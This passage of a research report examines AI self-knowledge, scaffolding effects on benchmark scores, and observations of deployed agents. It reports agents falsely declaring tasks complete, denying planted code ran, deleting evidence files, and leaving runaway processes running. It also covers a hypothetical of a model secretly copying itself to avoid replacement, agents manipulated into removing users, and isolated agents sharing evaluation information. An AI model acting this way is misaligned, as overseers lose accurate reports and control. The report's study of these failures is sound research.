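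These results are better evidence than the averages because each isolates one part of a scaffold. In this study, missing information and the wording of instructions mattered more than the number of calls. Some caution is needed because Gringras built the experiment mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus left out, map-reduce's overall effect was still −5.6 points, compared with −7.3 when it was included.

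### What may carry over to self-knowledge

Neither study was designed to measure self-knowledge. GAIA's questions are about the world, and the safety benchmarks test how a model treats people and requests. The closest either study comes to measuring self-knowledge is a control test in Gringras's study, which used 500 two-option questions from a collection labelled "self-awareness". One question is whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. Gringras counts the test as factual recall, which seems right, since a textbook would contain most of the answers.

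The only significant change any scaffold made to a model's score on this test was an increase for Opus, from 49.2% to 60.0% with map-reduce. Opus started at about chance, so it is hard to know what improved. Across all the models, map-reduce changed 30.9% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but the average score moved by only 0.8 points. The score on a self-knowledge test could also stay stable while just as many answers change.

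The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to self-knowledge tests, because those tests can reward different things. For instance, a scaffold that already contains the model's name can raise a situational-awareness score by passing it on. It is more likely that the same scaffold will still help one model and harm another, and that information will sometimes fail to reach the call that needs it.

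Question format may also matter. On matched sycophancy questions, Opus gave the independent answer 42.1% of the time when it chose from options and 75.0% when it wrote freely. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the free ones, so some of this difference may come from the scoring. If a self-knowledge experiment used options for the bare model and free conversation for the agent, any difference between the two could also come partly from the format or the scoring.

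### Separating the model from the scaffold

A simple formula helps to keep these effects apart. For model *m* in scaffold *s*,

$$\mathrm{score}(m,s) = \mu + \alpha(m) + \beta(s) + \gamma(m,s)$$

μ is the average score over all the combinations tested. α(m) is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β(s) is the same for the scaffold. The *interaction*, γ(m,s), is the part of the score that comes from pairing this model with this scaffold and can't be predicted from the two averages. A direct call counts as one of the scaffolds, with its own β and γ.

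Suppose model A scores 40 bare and 70 with a scaffold, and model B scores 55 and 60.

| | Bare | Scaffolded | Average | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 | −1.25 |
| Model B | 55 | 60 | 57.5 | +1.25 |
| Average | 47.5 | 65 | μ = 56.25 | |
| β | −8.75 | +8.75 | | |

Without the interaction term γ, the formula would predict 56.25 − 1.25 + 8.75 = 63.75 for A with the scaffold. A scores 70, so γ is +6.25 for that combination. It is also +6.25 for B without the scaffold, and −6.25 for the other two combinations. B leads by 15 points without the scaffold and A leads by 10 with it, so the ranking reverses. A gains 30 points from the scaffold and B gains 5, a difference of 25 points.

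Suppose one laboratory publishes only A's scaffolded score and another publishes only B's bare score. A appears to lead by 15 points, although B has the higher average. The two γ terms are equal and cancel out, so the apparent lead is 17.5 points from the scaffold minus B's 2.5-point lead in average score.

A difference between two models' gains can depend on the scale. A model that starts at 90% can't gain 30 points, and a gap in percentage points may shrink or disappear when researchers use log-odds instead. A reversal in which model scores higher is more robust, because no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can undo it. Gringras's data contain such a reversal. Opus resisted sycophancy more often than GPT-5.2 when asked directly (49.0% vs. 42.5%), but less often with map-reduce (32.2% vs. 45.8%).

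Interactions also take a lot of data to measure, since four uncertain scores go into each difference in gains. If each score in the example came from a separate set of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference would run from about 6 to 44. Asking the same questions in every condition usually narrows the interval.

### From a questionnaire to an agent

Researchers often test a bare model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. To learn about an agent from the answers, they have to assume that the model's responses carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it has a scaffold. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption *scaffold-generalization* and think it is probably false.

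In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. The question is whether it will. An agent in that position would instead see things such as messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model and a folder of deployment instructions. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced, and nobody would have suggested making a copy.

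The agent's inputs are therefore longer and messier. Its outputs are sequences of commands rather than a choice among options. It sees the result of each action and adjusts, and its scaffold may give it plans and memories that a bare model lacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence of differences in all four areas. For example, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents.

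Some of their evidence is weaker than this. They point to large improvements in ability when models get tools, but large improvements can still be predictable. If a scaffold added 20 points to every model's score, one could predict an agent's score by adding 20 to the bare model's. Prediction fails when the interaction between model and scaffold is large, as it was for sycophancy with map-reduce. They also suggest that there would be little reason to build scaffolds if one could infer their effects from a bare model's answers, but one would still have to build the scaffold to get the improvement.

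In their appendix, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that current models know how they would act inside a scaffold. Defending questionnaires on the grounds that a model can predict its own behaviour as an agent would require this knowledge, and the model would also have to report it truthfully. A model's pre-training text contains no record of its own behaviour, later training does little to teach it to predict itself, and a short description leaves out most of what would affect the outcome. They accept Binder and colleagues' finding that models can learn to predict simple features of their answers, but predicting an agent's conduct is much harder. The model would also have to predict the effects of software it may know nothing about.

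They call their evidence preliminary and allow that questionnaires may be valid for models used only in chat. One could also reply that bare-model tests isolate the part that deployments share. A company may replace its scaffold, and other companies will build scaffolds the model's developer never sees, but all of them use the same weights.

This reply is right that the ability belongs to the model if the model can detect its own errors in a single call. The ability then doesn't depend on a scaffold, and any developer can try to use it. But the model's score without a scaffold is a poor estimate of how much of the ability carries over to other setups, because a direct call has its own prompt and answer format. In the formula, that score includes β and γ for the direct call as well as α for the model. Averaging the model's scores over several scaffolds and the direct call would give a better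 estimate, and the spread of those scores would show how far to trust it. The losses with map-reduce also show that an ability the model has without a scaffold doesn't always appear within one.

### Five conditions for a self-knowledge test

A scaffold can add facts, computation and a monitor all at once, so an experiment on self-knowledge needs to compare more than a bare model and a scaffolded one. The design below, made for this report, separates these additions by giving the same questions to five arrangements. The scores are invented.

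| Condition | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | One call with the question | 50 |
| Same facts | One call, plus the information the scaffold would supply | 68 |
| Same computation | One call, with room for as much reasoning as the scaffold uses in total | 57 |
| Full scaffold | The facts, the extra calls and the monitor | 80 |
| Monitor swapped | The full scaffold, with a different model doing the monitoring | 79 |

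The scaffold raises the score by 30 points over the bare model. Adding only the facts raises it by 18, so much of the improvement comes from giving the model information. For a question such as "Which model are you?", that information could account for all of the improvement. Adding only computation raises the score by 7, and this gain comes from the network's own processing, without added facts.

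Those two gains add up to 25 points and leave 5 unexplained. The remaining 5 could come from the way the scaffold arranges its calls, or from facts and reasoning being more useful together than apart. A sixth condition, a single call with both the facts and the computation, would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored 80, the separate calls would have added nothing to the score.

**Swapping the monitor** for another model lowers the score by 1 point, which gives little reason to think that the original model has privileged access to its own errors. This substitution test works best if the two models also swap roles. A small difference doesn't prove that the models are equal, though. Gringras decided in advance to count effects within 2 points either way as equivalent, then checked whether the confidence interval lay inside that range. An experimenter who wants to conclude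 that a model has no special advantage should do the same.

The safest way to set up the facts condition is to copy the information from the scaffolded run on the same question, leaving out the monitor's comments, because those are what the experiment is meant to explain. A notes file is an awkward case because it can contain results of the model's earlier computation, such as "two of my last three date conversions were wrong". It would help to test the model's own notes separately from facts such as the date.

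Computation is also hard to match. A scaffold may reread the same text in several calls, and a single call may stop long before it reaches its token limit. Counting the tokens each condition generates is a reasonable start. A developer could instead ask the bare model several times and take a vote, but that would be a small scaffold. The instructions need to match too, because their wording had a large effect in Gringras's four-call chains. If the critic's prompt includes an instruction to look for mistakes, the single call's prompt should include it too.

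None of the five conditions shows whether the model uses the monitor's result. To test this, the experimenter can run the full scaffold again with the monitor's comments shuffled among the questions, as in the return test.

### What to report

Starace suggests a cheap minimum, which is to run a benchmark with at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the headline figure is fragile. Gringras asks for more, including results in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and a check that important instructions reach every call. For self-knowledge, a report should disclose at least the following:

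- **The unit tested.** This means the exact version of each model, whether it could write out its reasoning, and whether the score belongs to a single call or the whole system.
- **What each call received.** A diagram of the scaffold is not enough. In map-reduce, Gringras found multiple-choice options in 75 of 150 prompts for splitting up the question, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that went to the calls answering the parts.
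- **What the scaffold did.** Readers need to know how often it made a second call, used a tool or changed an answer. Otherwise, a scaffold that hardly ever acted may look like one that had no effect.
- **Tools and computation in every condition.** The ReAct arm of the GAIA experiment shows how a difference in tools can pass for a difference in structure.
- **Failed runs, counted both ways.** Besides halving the gap for Opus on GAIA, this choice can reverse the sign of an effect. On the multiple-choice safety questions, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 when they didn't count.
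- **Results for each model and each kind of question.** An average of +0.4 points for map-reduce on sycophancy would not have warned anyone about a fall of 16.8 points for Opus.
- **The source of each fact about the model.** If the software supplied the model's name or its past error rate, the report should give the score without that information too.

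## Observations of agents at work

When an agent has been running for two hours, its user wants to know what it has done, whether it worked and how much is left. Liu and colleagues count judgments of progress as a form of metacognitive monitoring, but any single call to the network may not contain the answer. The network keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a record of an action survives only in text that the software passes on, in a file, or in the state of whatever the agent changed.

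It is natural to test this kind of self-knowledge over a whole run. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes scoring the full sequence of model calls, tool calls and results, because two agents can complete the same share of tasks but fail for quite different reasons. The paper leaves the experiment to future work, so for now much of the evidence comes from people watching agents work.

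### Reports of finished work

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) watched six agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to chat channels, stored files and scheduled tasks. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run commands on its own virtual machine and had access to email and the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. In "several" of the eleven case studies (the paper gives no exact count), an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

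The clearest case involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner emailed it a fictional password, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After looking for alternatives and asking twice for confirmation, it reset its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. Because the reset had cut off Ash's access to its mail, Ash could not check its report in the obvious way.

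A later false report had a different cause. Ash had published researchers' names without asking, and one of them pressed it to erase the names from its memory. Ash deleted them from its files and said that the record was gone. A second researcher then noticed that Ash had admitted in a private conversation to knowing the first one. The names were gone from Ash's files but were still in the text of the current session, which the software was passing to the model.

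In the same dispute, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it replied to the next person who addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to filter messages or stop its own processing, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here. Each announcement was a prediction of Ash's own behaviour, and it was false because the software ran the model whenever a message arrived. The model would have needed this information about the software to predict Ash's behaviour correctly.

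Agents sometimes recognized a problem with their work but did not act on it. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watch on a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop. It then left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version. This is roughly what Nelson and Narens meant by monitoring without control.

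In one case, an observer understood an agent's situation better than the agent itself did at first, the reverse of the usual idea of privileged access. Flux, another of the agents, saw its own Discord messages come back labelled with its user ID and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash, which was only reading the channel, correctly explained what was happening. Flux worked it out after about six minutes.

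Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that a failure can happen, and one example is enough for that. They deliberately provoked the agents and did not try to estimate how often agents make false reports. The cases also can't show whether the model or the software was at fault, because nobody repeated a request with only one of them changed. For instance, Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, but that isn't evidence that Claude would have done better, because the agents running on each model faced different people and requests.

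*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), a more controlled study, compares agents' final reports with independent logs of what ran. Module shadowing occurs when a program tries to load a software module but loads a different file with the same name. Agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of the 62 trials that triggered it. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the planted code had run, although the logs showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. In some runs, agents showed awareness of the problem while working but did not consistently include it in the final report. These rates come from runs that contained a trap, and they may differ in ordinary work.

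### Logs, notes, checks and tests

Much of the software around an agent exists to keep such records for it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this software using the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's idea that a good aid changes the task and not only the person's ability to do it. A shopping list turns a problem of recall into one of recognition without changing the shopper's memory. Similarly, an agent with a project file can read which steps it has finished instead of reconstructing them.

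One example is an agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the result. Without outside help, the model must keep the project's structure, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. The same model can instead be given stored memory that supplies the background and a harness that orders the steps, validates outputs and handles failures.

Agents can learn about their own work from at least four kinds of record, which fail in different ways.

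| Record | What it contains | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Commands and their results, saved by the software | A command can succeed without achieving its purpose, like Ash's reset |
| Memory file | What the model or someone else wrote down | It can be incomplete, out of date or tampered with |
| State check | How things are now | It can miss what happened earlier |
| Test | Whether the result meets a stated condition | It covers only what its author thought of |

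The module-shadowing trials contain an example of the third fault. The planted code left a marker file when it ran. In one trial, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. Anyone checking only the final state could have concluded that the code had never run. The logs preserved the evidence because the agent's changes did not affect them.

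**OpenClaw's memory** includes files describing the agent's identity, instructions and owner, which the software inserts into the prompt on every turn. It also includes a long-term memory file, daily logs and a search tool. The agent can rewrite all of these files. Before the software condenses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important.

This arrangement let Ash keep notes about itself, but it also gave other people a way to influence it. One researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to a jointly written "constitution", which the researcher could still edit. Rules added later led Ash to remove people from the chat server and to try to get other agents to shut down. Someone could tamper with a file of notes about the agent's own mistakes in much the same way, as in the earlier example of an intruder who adds a flattering line about date conversions.

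What an agent learned in one conversation could also be unavailable to it in another. When someone changed their display name to match the owner's, Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused to obey. The same person then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and accepted the false identity.

None of these observations shows how much a stored record helps, since there was no matching agent without one. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) compared four GPT-5-class models with and without a memory store on a six-turn task about a trip. The context window was too small to hold the whole conversation, and the models were tested on their recall of five facts. They recalled none without the store and averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 with it.

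Every fact the agents missed was in the store, but they had failed to retrieve it. Agents saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once per run, and that search returned eight items. After the researchers made the software block duplicate entries, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. Upreti and colleagues also distinguish having a memory store from using it well. Without a store, telling the model to restate the facts in every reply also gave perfect recall, but the overhead grew as the conversation went on.

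Khan and Lipizzi's other experiment concerned self-knowledge, because it involved the agent's own actions rather than facts about a trip. Before each action, the software searched the memory store to see whether the agent had already done it. The researchers fixed the time available for searches and varied only the store's speed. With a fast store, none of 12 actions was redundant. An extra delay of 15 milliseconds raised the average number of redundant actions to about 1.5. A delay of 110 milliseconds left no time for any search, and the average reached 7.2. This last condition was in effect a removal test, and it shows that the agents repeated themselves when they lost access to the record.

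Khan and Lipizzi say that this second arrangement can count as extended working memory, if one accepts the usual functional sense of that term, because the software always consults the store and acts on what it finds, as Otto does with his notebook. Smart and colleagues denied that Digital Andy was an extended AI system, largely because the software did the consulting rather than the model. The two views are compatible only if they concern different subjects. The model and software together may remember what they have done even if the model alone does not. Zhou and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance.

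### A monitor for long searches

An agent can't tell from a record of its past actions that its current line of reasoning is going wrong. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to detect this in agents that answer hard questions through many rounds of searching and reading. A fast check runs at every step, and a slower one runs only when the fast check detects a possible problem.

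The cheap check rests on the idea that uncertainty is appropriate when the evidence is mixed. It computes two quantities at each step *t*. *Searching entropy*, SE, measures how widely the retrieved documents differ in meaning, much as semantic entropy does for sampled answers. *Reasoning entropy*, RE, is the average uncertainty in the network's token probabilities as it writes its reasoning. From steps in past successful searches, the software learns how much reasoning entropy usually goes with a given searching entropy, then measures the departure from it:

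$$\epsilon_t = \mathrm{RE}_t - (a\,\mathrm{SE}_t + b)$$

The software raises an alarm when an agent's RE differs from the expected RE by more than two standard deviations in either direction. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If five equally weighted documents split three to two between rival accounts, SE is 0.67 and the expected RE is 0.54. An agent with an RE of 0.25 is 0.29 below that, which exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the software flags it as too confident. If all five documents had agreed, the expected RE would have been 0.2, and the software would not have flagged the agent.

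After an alarm, a critic model receives the current step, two similar steps from successful searches and two from failed ones. It decides whether there is an error and, if so, writes advice that goes into the agent's next prompt. The stored experience comes from 500 earlier searches, which GPT-5.2 turned into short lessons. Every step in a failed search counts as a failure, even if the step itself was sound.

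The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of search tasks. In the middle column, an ordinary critic did the monitoring without the entropy comparison or the stored experience.

| Agent | No monitor | Ordinary critic | Sun and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| MiroThinker | 44.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2 | 34.8 | 41.1 |

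The monitor added 3–7% to the running time of the two agents that the researchers timed, compared with 12–22% for the ordinary critic, which ran at every step.

Most of the benefit seems to depend on the stored experience, which lets the critic compare the agent's behaviour with past successes and failures. On one set of 100 questions, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 51% alone and 62% with the full monitor. Removing only the stored experience lowered the score to 53%, and removing only searching entropy lowered it to 57%. Someone had to know the right answers to sort the past searches into successes and failures.

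These scores measure how well the agents answered questions, not how many of the flagged steps really contained errors. A separate test came closer to measuring error detection. Models read logs of failed runs by other multi-agent systems and tried to find the step where things went wrong. With stored experience, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14% to 51% on one set of logs and from 19% to 29% on another. But the models were looking for other systems' mistakes, so they were not using any special knowledge of themselves.

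The search agents did not need to monitor themselves either. The critic was always Qwen3-30B, a different model from two of the three agents it advised. The third agent had the same weights as its critic and gained the most, at 13.9 points, but it also started from the lowest score and had the most room to improve. The arrangement does pass the return test by design, because the advice reaches the agent and shapes its next step. The agent receives the critic's opinion in words but not the entropy figures, which stay in the software.

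### Knowledge spread across many agents

Records can also connect agents that their developers meant to keep apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged information about their July 2026 evaluation through a shared message board. An agent that joined late could read what others had already worked out. The group could therefore have known things about its situation that were not present in any one call, and experiments on evaluation awareness that question a single model would miss them.

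Some of the agents' beliefs about the scoring were wrong, so the board could spread mistakes as well as knowledge. To find out whether the board left a typical agent better informed, an experimenter would have to give the same evaluation to similar agents with and without access to the board, then ask each the same questions about the evaluation.
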